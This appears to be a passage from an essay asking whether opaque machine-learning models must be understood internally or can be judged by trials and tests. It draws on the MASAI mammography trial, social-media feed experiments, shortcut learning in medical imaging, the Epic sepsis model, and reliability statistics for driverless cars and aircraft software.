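Breast screening normally requires two radiologists to read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial deep-learning program. Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings. They could see its output but not how it arrived at a score.

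The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after the screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, so a lower rate of interval cancers is a better sign of benefit than a higher number of cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

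| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the number of readings that radiologists had to do by 44%.

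The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, or about 11 fewer cancers among about 53,000 women. That difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if the trial ruled out a 20% rise, which it did. The trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists can do far less reading without a large increase in interval cancers. It does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, although the summary in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credited AI with the 12% reduction.

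The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. In MASAI, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused any trouble (overdiagnosis), in which case the women received treatment they didn't need.

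When the trial's interim results came out, an expert told the Science Media Centre that a breakdown of the cancers by grade and type would help to show whether overdiagnosis was a serious worry. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* has since reported that most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this to suggest a real benefit. That may well be right, but the inference relies on a theory of how small cancers develop if untreated, and London's history of breast cancer surgery is a reason to be careful with such theories. Longer follow-up would help to settle the question, whereas a better understanding of the network would not show how the tumours would have developed without treatment.

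The trial has other limits. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the researchers studied one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, worked with moderately to highly experienced radiologists, and did not collect data on race or ethnicity. More evidence should come from England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a new programme there will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

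MASAI addresses the worry that doctors will ignore an opaque model. The trial measured how well radiologists and Transpara performed together, so the results already include the effect of any radiologists disregarding Transpara's scores.

Another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, looked at what happens when doctors act on an AI's forecast. It studied women whose mammograms were clear but whom an AI model rated as high risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among women who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This is good evidence that scanning these women catches cancers earlier. To find out whether the model picks women better than a simpler rule would, researchers would also need to scan women chosen by that rule.

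### Simulated patients and real prescriptions

Microsoft's research on a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO produced more striking figures than MASAI but weaker evidence of benefit. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, in which a single language model plays five doctors with different jobs. One ranks the likely diagnoses, for example, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. The team turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations and tested the system on them.

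Each consultation begins with a few sentences about the patient. The system, or a human physician, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A second language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. If the diagnostician orders a test that isn't in the file, this model generates a result consistent with the rest of the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. A third model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct. Physicians who checked 508 of the second model's replies flagged eight as possible problems and judged that none had given away the diagnosis.

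In October 2026 Microsoft published a further study in *Science*. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO got 83% of the very hard cases right, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%. Physicians in the 2025 study averaged only 20%, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on which physicians take part and what they are allowed to look up.

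These impressive results show that people can measure an opaque system's diagnostic skill in some detail. But nobody received any treatment, and some of the test results were invented. A correct diagnosis helps a real patient only if there is a treatment and the doctor believes the diagnosis in time to give it. Extra tests can also do harm. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also distinguishes accuracy in a simulation from patient outcomes, and reports that a hospital study is planned. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, made a similar point to TechSpot about an OpenAI model that did well at emergency diagnosis. He thought the model might be ready for use, but said nobody yet knew how to bring it into hospitals "in ways that actually improve care".

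Utah is gathering evidence on an AI prescriber while patients use it. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot can run for 12 months, and the state does not endorse the technology. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and must share data with the state or with auditors the state has vetted.

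The pilot follows London's advice to keep to a narrow use, and the staged review limits how many people a bad model could hurt before someone noticed. But the review only measures whether a physician finds each prescription acceptable. It can't show whether patients' skin improved more than it would have otherwise, since acne often gets better or worse without treatment. Utah would need a comparison group to show that. The choice of group matters because Nolla's AI might do no better than a dermatologist and still benefit people who would never have seen one.

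### Experiments on social media feeds

Benefit to society as a whole is harder to define. Social media companies use models to decide which posts each user sees first, usually by predicting what the user will respond to, and critics blame these models for making politics more hostile. Few outsiders understand the models in detail, but researchers can still learn something about their effects by comparing people who see a feed ranked by one of these models with people who see a different feed, such as one that shows the newest posts first.

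In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which they randomly assigned about 5,000 American users of X to the ranked feed or the newest-first feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one used X more, and their views on several political questions, including the war in Ukraine, became more conservative. People who switched in the other direction did not become less conservative. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. Neither switch had a significant effect on people's hostility towards the other party.

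*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted without X's help. About 1,250 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to political opponents, and moved them up for some volunteers and down for others. People who saw fewer of these posts became warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became colder by a similar amount.

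An earlier experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), found less of an effect. Working with Meta, the researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes hardly changed.

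The ranking could still have affected people's attitudes before the experiment. The experiment on X found effects from turning ranking on but not from turning it off, and Guess and colleagues tested only the latter. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had also made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to reduce misinformation, so the feed used for comparison was not quite the usual one. To interpret the experiment correctly, people needed to know that Meta had changed the model and when. Meta could disclose this without anyone knowing how the model works internally.

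### What trials leave out

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users and left everyone else's alone. Let Y(*a*, *b*) be the average outcome, such as hostility to the other party, for people whose own feed is of type *a* when everyone else's is of type *b*. An experiment that gives a few people the newest-first feed measures

Y(ranked, ranked) − Y(newest, ranked)

A government deciding whether to ban ranked feeds would want to know

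Y(ranked, ranked) − Y(newest, newest)

Changing one person's feed can have a very different effect from changing everyone's. If politicians and newspapers write angry posts because the ranking promotes them, one person who switches to a newest-first feed will still see angry posts. If everybody switched, the politicians and newspapers might write something else.

Lending has the same problem. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the people who would repay, and their mistakes are independent. A borrower who would repay and applies to all three has a 0.1% chance of being refused by all of them. If the lenders all buy the same model and feed it the same data, the chance is 10%. A trial at any one lender would give the same error rate in both situations. Researchers can sometimes measure these wider effects more accurately by randomly choosing whole towns or hospitals to use a model,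 but that doesn't work when the effects spread across a country.

Understanding how a lending model works would give people only limited help in predicting what happens when every lender uses it. They need to know what data the lenders share and what refused borrowers do next. Examining the networks' internal computations might reveal that two lenders' models are likely to make the same mistakes, but running both models on the same applications could reveal this too.

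Trials also tend to end before slow harms appear. MASAI's researchers followed women for two years, which is too short to find out whether radiologists who read fewer mammograms gradually get worse at it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides some evidence of a similar effect in another field. After doctors at four Polish centres began using AI to look for growths in the bowel, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The researchers did not assign the doctors at random, so something else may explain the fall.

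Knowing how a model works can suggest which slow harms to look for, but people still have to check whether those harms occur. If engineers know that a ranking model favours posts that provoke replies, they have a reason to watch for a rise in provocative posts. Aspirin, London's own example, shows that a serious harm can go unnoticed despite both apparently good results and knowledge of how something works. Drug companies had sold aspirin for about 80 years before doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children. By then scientists had known for about ten years how aspirin relieves pain, but that hadn't revealed the danger. Researchers found it by comparing children who had the illness with children who did not.

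Finally, somebody has to decide what to measure and how much each result matters. MASAI's 20% margin is one such decision. There were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women under standard reading, so the researchers would call AI support "non-inferior" if they could rule out more than about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Someone more worried about a shortage of radiologists might accept a wider margin, and a woman with a family history of breast cancer might want a narrower one. Meta's newest-first feed made people spend less time on Facebook, which is bad for Meta's revenue and may be good for its users.

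A trial can measure each effect separately, but its results do not determine how many minutes of a radiologist's time are worth one missed cancer. Understanding the network would not determine this either, as in the sepsis example. Knowing the objective that developers trained a model to pursue is useful, since a feed that maximises time on the platform reflects a judgement about what matters that its users may not share. The developers chose that objective, so they can disclose it even if they do not know how the finished model achieves it.

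## Whether good test results carry over to new conditions

A trial shows how a model did for certain people at a certain time. People who adopt the model because of the trial expect it to do as well for other people or in later years. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a model and the cases it handles in use. Premise 2 of the necessity claim is most plausible under distribution shift, because two models can earn the same test score by computing different things and then behave differently when conditions change.

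The usual test is unlikely to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut that would fail in new conditions. Developers set aside a random sample of their patient records, train the model on the rest, and score it on the sample. The patients in the sample went to the same hospitals in the same years and received the same kind of care as those in the training records, so a shortcut that works on the training records will usually work on the sample too.

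Medical researchers often report a model's test score as an AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and usually safer for them. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

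The team decided not to use the networks on patients because of a rule it found in a different model. That model learned readable rules from the same kind of records, and one was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but when asked about the model's rule that asthmatics were less likely to die of it, they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably also notice breathing trouble early and get help sooner. If a hospital had used the model's forecasts to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatics the care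 that made those forecasts accurate.

Testing on held-out records could not have revealed this fault. The asthmatics in those records had received intensive care too, so a model scored better by predicting that they would live. A test at another hospital would not have revealed it either if doctors there treated asthmatics the same way.

The team knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. It rejected the networks because it could not tell what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then have classed them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but it appeared as a single negative weight, which the team could change.

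Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They fitted a type of model that people can read:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how many points one fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, adds to or subtracts from the risk score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. One extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least a point, which would raise a patient's risk from 11% to about 25%. Doctors can look at every curve and redraw or delete any that would mislead.

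This model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and the much less readable random forests (0.846). It had learned the asthma pattern and also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the rules from the 1990s had not revealed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, got earlier and more aggressive care.

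The case is a good argument for readable models, but nobody looked inside the neural networks. The team inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern because another model had found it in the data. The inference is reasonable, but it means the readable model revealed a fact about the records rather than about the networks. A hospital could use a readable model to study its data and still use an opaque one on patients. It could also test the opaque model by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. This requires only black-box access, but someone has to think of testing asthma first, and the team does not seem to have thought of testing chest pain until it saw the curve.

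### London's reply

London, who would judge medical models by trials, argues that the forecast of a lower risk of death for asthmatics was correct. The records showed how likely patients were to die with the care they normally received, and asthmatics who received that care were less likely to die. The mistake would have been to use the forecast to decide who could go without the care. A hospital could use it to find patients who do badly under standard treatment and may need more.

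London adds that the problem extends beyond asthma, since every patient's outcome depends partly on treatment. He argues that with fuller treatment records, even a simple model would learn that asthmatics who don't get intensive care are in great danger. (This would work only if the records included some asthmatics who didn't get it.) He concludes that people should work out which decisions a dataset can support, test the model on those decisions, and not use it for others.

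Caruana agrees with much of this. In 2017 Caruana wrote that whether a model is correct depends on its use, and that an insurer, for example, would want the asthma pattern left in. Slides by Caruana (2022) likewise describe the original model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. However, Caruana thinks people need to see what a model has learned before they can decide whether it suits a purpose, while London thinks they need to test it for that purpose.

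London is right that people could have foreseen the problem without understanding any model, because the records came from treated patients and the plan was to withhold hospital treatment from some of them. His rule would also have ruled out using the networks on patients, since nobody had tested them on the decision to send people home.

But it is not clear how anyone could safely run that test. A trial would involve sending asthmatics home, and some might die before the researchers noticed a problem. The trial might even look like a success. Suppose 10,000 patients receive standard care and another 10,000 receive the care the model recommends, with 500 asthmatics in each group. Under standard care, 25 asthmatics and 1,045 other patients die. The model is better than standard care at identifying high-risk patients who don't have asthma, so only 950 of the other patients die in its group,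 but 75 asthmatics die. Total deaths fall from 1,070 to 1,025, even though deaths among asthmatics triple.

Researchers who analyzed asthmatics separately would notice a threefold rise. But they could easily miss a smaller harm to a smaller group, especially if they had no reason to look at that group. In this case, a readable model would make the trial safer by showing which patients to watch or exclude.

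### Networks that recognised the hospital

The asthma pattern would cause the same error in a model at any hospital that gave asthmatics the same care. Other shortcuts predict well only in the places the training data came from, so testing the model elsewhere can expose them.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia. It had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

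About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from NIH. Someone who rated every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would get an AUC of 0.861. A network can do something similar if it can tell where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a small metal marker in each image to show left and right, and the markers often differed between hospitals. The network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

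To test whether networks would exploit this, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
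| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a patient's hospital was a stronger clue to whether they had pneumonia, the networks did better on images from the original hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is convincing. Zech and colleagues found the fault by testing the networks elsewhere and confirmed it by changing the training data. They also looked inside the network that identified hospitals, using maps of the image areas that most influenced its answer, and the maps highlighted the metal markers.

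Inspection had a larger role in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Following the approach of several published systems, the researchers trained networks on X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from scientific papers and websites, and X-rays of patients without it from NIH. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

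The researchers then mapped which parts of each image most affected the network's prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the edges of the picture and the patient's shoulders. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between an image of a patient with COVID-19 and an image of one without. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the patient without it by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The researchers used the maps to choose what to test, but the test itself required only black-box access to the network.

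DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. They found that networks given images from new hospitals could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-ray passed through the body. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could score well at both by recognising men.

They conclude that explanation methods should be required before such models are used on patients. Their study shows that these methods are useful, but not that people need them to find this sort of fault. Anyone who knew that the images of sick and healthy patients came from different sources had good reason to expect trouble. Collecting more images from the same sources would not remove the problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcuts are not confined to COVID-19 or to particular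 network designs, and that extra data does not necessarily help.

### Identical training, different models

Sometimes the training data cannot determine which of two rules a model should learn. Suppose a lender's records include income, *x*₁, and spending, *x*₂, and the two are equal for every past borrower. For any number *a*, the formula

*f* = *a x*₁ + (1 − *a*) *x*₂

gives the same score to every borrower in the records. If a new applicant has *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 6, the score is 2 when *a* = 1 but 6 when *a* = 0. No amount of testing on the old records would tell these models apart. A single invented application could do it, if someone thought to make income and spending differ.

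*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently in other conditions. To check for this, the researchers trained the same kind of network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets things such as the starting weights.

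They trained ten networks in this way to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The ten had similar AUCs on the standard test but differed significantly more on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. In a larger experiment, 50 networks that classify everyday photographs all got about 76% right, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

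An underspecified procedure may produce one network that handles a new camera well and another that handles it badly, and a hospital cannot tell from the test score which it has bought. In the asthma case, by contrast, ten networks would probably share the fault, because any accurate model trained on the pneumonia records would tend to learn the asthma pattern, which improves the forecasts.

The experiments are strong evidence that a good score on held-out data is not enough to predict how a model will behave in new conditions. But D'Amour and colleagues found the differences by running the networks on new images, not by examining their weights. They recommend "stress tests", which check a model's outputs on inputs chosen or designed for the purpose. Their evidence therefore supports premise 2 much more for people who see only ordinary test results than for people who can run the model on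 inputs they choose.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that warns doctors when a patient is at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan Medical School tested it on their hospital's patients and published the results in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model's AUC was 0.63, that it identified 33% of patients with sepsis, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. According to MedCity News (2021), the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients but identified 7% of the sepsis patients whom doctors had missed.

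In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. Epic and the team had therefore partly measured different things.

Andrew Wong, the first author of the Michigan study, later led a study of Epic's second version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It suggests that using antibiotics as a predictor also contributed to the first version's poor results. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. A model can therefore improve its score by responding to that suspicion, but its alert then tells the doctor little. This is much the same kind of shortcut as the metal markers.

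The first version was proprietary, but it was a logistic regression, which is a relatively simple model. People could have raised the question about antibiotics from a list of its inputs alone. But a hospital could not have used that list to work out how accurate the alerts were, and accuracy varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests by outside researchers produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

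Epic replaced the logistic regression with a model that combines many decision trees, which is harder to read. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Here, people learned from comparing results that the less readable model was better.

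Even so, results from one site were a poor guide to results at another. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to send an alert at a score of 14, and another at 37. With each site's alert score set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Although all four systems had already tuned the model to their own past records, Wong and colleagues still advise each hospital to run its own test.

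### Guessing which conditions matter

The Michigan researchers wanted to know how Epic's model performed on their own patients, and they could test that directly without a theory of how it might fail. People have to guess how a model might fail when they care about conditions they cannot yet sample, such as next year's scanners or a change in treatment. D'Amour and colleagues had to choose which changes to test, and they picked pixelation and a new camera from many possibilities.

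A lending model with 600 inputs has 179,700 pairs of inputs that might have moved together in the training data and might stop doing so later, and nearly 36 million groups of three. A computer could vary many of these automatically, but someone would still have to supply the right forecast for each case. With images, there is no list of features to work through. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. They noticed only after going through images by hand that the two departments used different makes of scanner and that one stored its pictures with the colours inverted.

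Researchers can test for shortcuts they already suspect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for such shortcuts in collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In one collection, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed which patients had the disease. The detectors found no shortcuts in three other collections, but those could still contain shortcuts that the detectors were not built to find.

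Developers can rely less on guesswork without looking inside a model. They can test it at many hospitals, so that the conditions that vary include some nobody thought of. They can also train several copies with different random seeds and see where the copies disagree. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of their 50 photograph networks disagreed on about 25% of ordinary pictures but 51% of pictures showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. People can therefore use disagreement as a warning that a case is unfamiliar, even before they know why.

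Neither method is much help when every copy learns the same shortcut and it works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network might learn to recognise the tube. It could do well on X-rays from hospitals everywhere but miss untreated patients who have just arrived at an emergency department. Inspection would be most useful here, because a map that highlighted the tube would prompt a radiologist to test the network on patients without one.

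However, such maps show only which parts of an image a network responds to, not what it has detected there. A highlighted lung could mean that the network has found signs of disease or just a difference in the image's exposure. Zech and colleagues used a network with nearly seven million weights, and they call the available methods for finding out what drives its predictions "inexact".

People also have to recognise that a pattern is suspicious. The asthma rule stood out because doctors knew that asthma was dangerous. The same readable model showed a small jump in the risk of death at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether this came from retirement, a change in health insurance or chance. Experiments can test whether explanations lead people to notice shortcuts in practice.

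In most of these cases, knowing more about the data would have prevented the mistake. Hospitals had given asthmatics intensive care, the COVID-19 images came from different sources than the other images, and doctors order antibiotics when they suspect infection. People could have learned all of this without examining a network. This counts against premise 3, that only understanding how a model works can settle what its outputs leave open. Inspecting a model can still help, because people often don't ask about the data until they see a strange result, such as the asthma rule.

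## How much testing it takes to show that serious failures are rare

Even when test conditions match those in use, a test can miss a rare fault. If a lender's network badly misjudges one applicant in a million, a test on 10,000 applicants will almost certainly not reveal it. Errors this rare may not matter much to the lender, but a car or an aircraft that fails as rarely can still kill people. People can calculate how many tests they need from how rare the failure is, without knowing how the system works.

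### The basic count

Suppose a system fails in a fraction ε of cases, and testers run it on *m* cases drawn independently from those it will meet in use. Each test has a chance of 1 − ε of showing no failure, so the chance that all of them show none is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Testers who want to see a failure with probability at least 1 − η need e^(−εm) to be no larger than η, which gives

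m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the testers need about 3/ε tests. If the system fails once in a million cases, that is 3 million tests. A million tests would produce one failure on average, but the chance of seeing at least one would be only 63%.

By the same calculation, if a system passes 3 million tests without a failure, then either it fails less than once in a million cases or the testers had luck that comes at most one time in 20. If the system fails once, the testers need about 4.7 million tests in total, with no second failure, to support the same conclusion.

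In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they started from human drivers' record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

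Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit, because testers have to record many deaths. The random error in a count of *n* deaths is about √n, so a margin of 20% at 95% confidence requires 1.96/√n = 0.2, or about 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to reach that count. More common outcomes take far less driving to test. Americans reported about 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet's injury rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before developers released the cars.

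### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft software engineers had already faced this arithmetic at much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that a critical system in an airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They calculate that this rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

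By the formula above, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. If a system just met that requirement, engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

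Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a person should believe. Someone who knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing should put the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand hours without failure therefore gives an even chance of another thousand. To have even odds of a billion more, a person would have to observe a billion hours without failure, or start with strong reasons to think the program was reliable.

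Engineers have tried to get round the problem by fixing each bug as they find it, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extending the line. Butler and Finelli did this with records of a program that failed on 98% of inputs after engineers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the faults that cause failures most often first, so each fault takes longer to find than the last, and removing it lowers the failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

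Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more simultaneous failures than they would expect if the failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for everybody, so different programmers get the same ones wrong. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often the versions fail together, and showing that this rate is low enough would again take centuries of testing.

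The problem is less severe for systems that receive few inputs and answer quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, which engineers can test in a tenth of a second, would need 16 days of testing, while a flight-control system would need over a million years. The lender's network is more like the first system. A computer could run it on 3 million old applications in an afternoon, but someone would need to know how each loan turned out. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so people now have more reason to worry about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

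### What certifiers of aircraft software add

Regulators certify aircraft software even though nobody can demonstrate the failure rate they want. They have relied on a standard called DO-178B and its successor, which require developers to write down what the software has to do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and have other people review both. For the most critical software, developers must also show by testing that every condition in every decision can change the result. If the code permits reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is closed, one test must change only the wheels and another only the throttle. The standard does not rely on statistical models of software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

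Much of this counts as understanding. A reviewer cannot trace a requirement to a line of code without knowing what the line is for, which is close to what Lipton called decomposability. Where tests cannot show that a system is safe enough, aircraft regulators insist that people be able to follow how it works, so aircraft software is a good precedent for the claim that understanding is necessary.

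It is less clear that this understanding gives them what the tests could not. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve software, and that nobody collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. A proof is also about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something about the real aircraft. People had written all the programs that Butler and Finelli discussed, and could read them, but this did not make it possible to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

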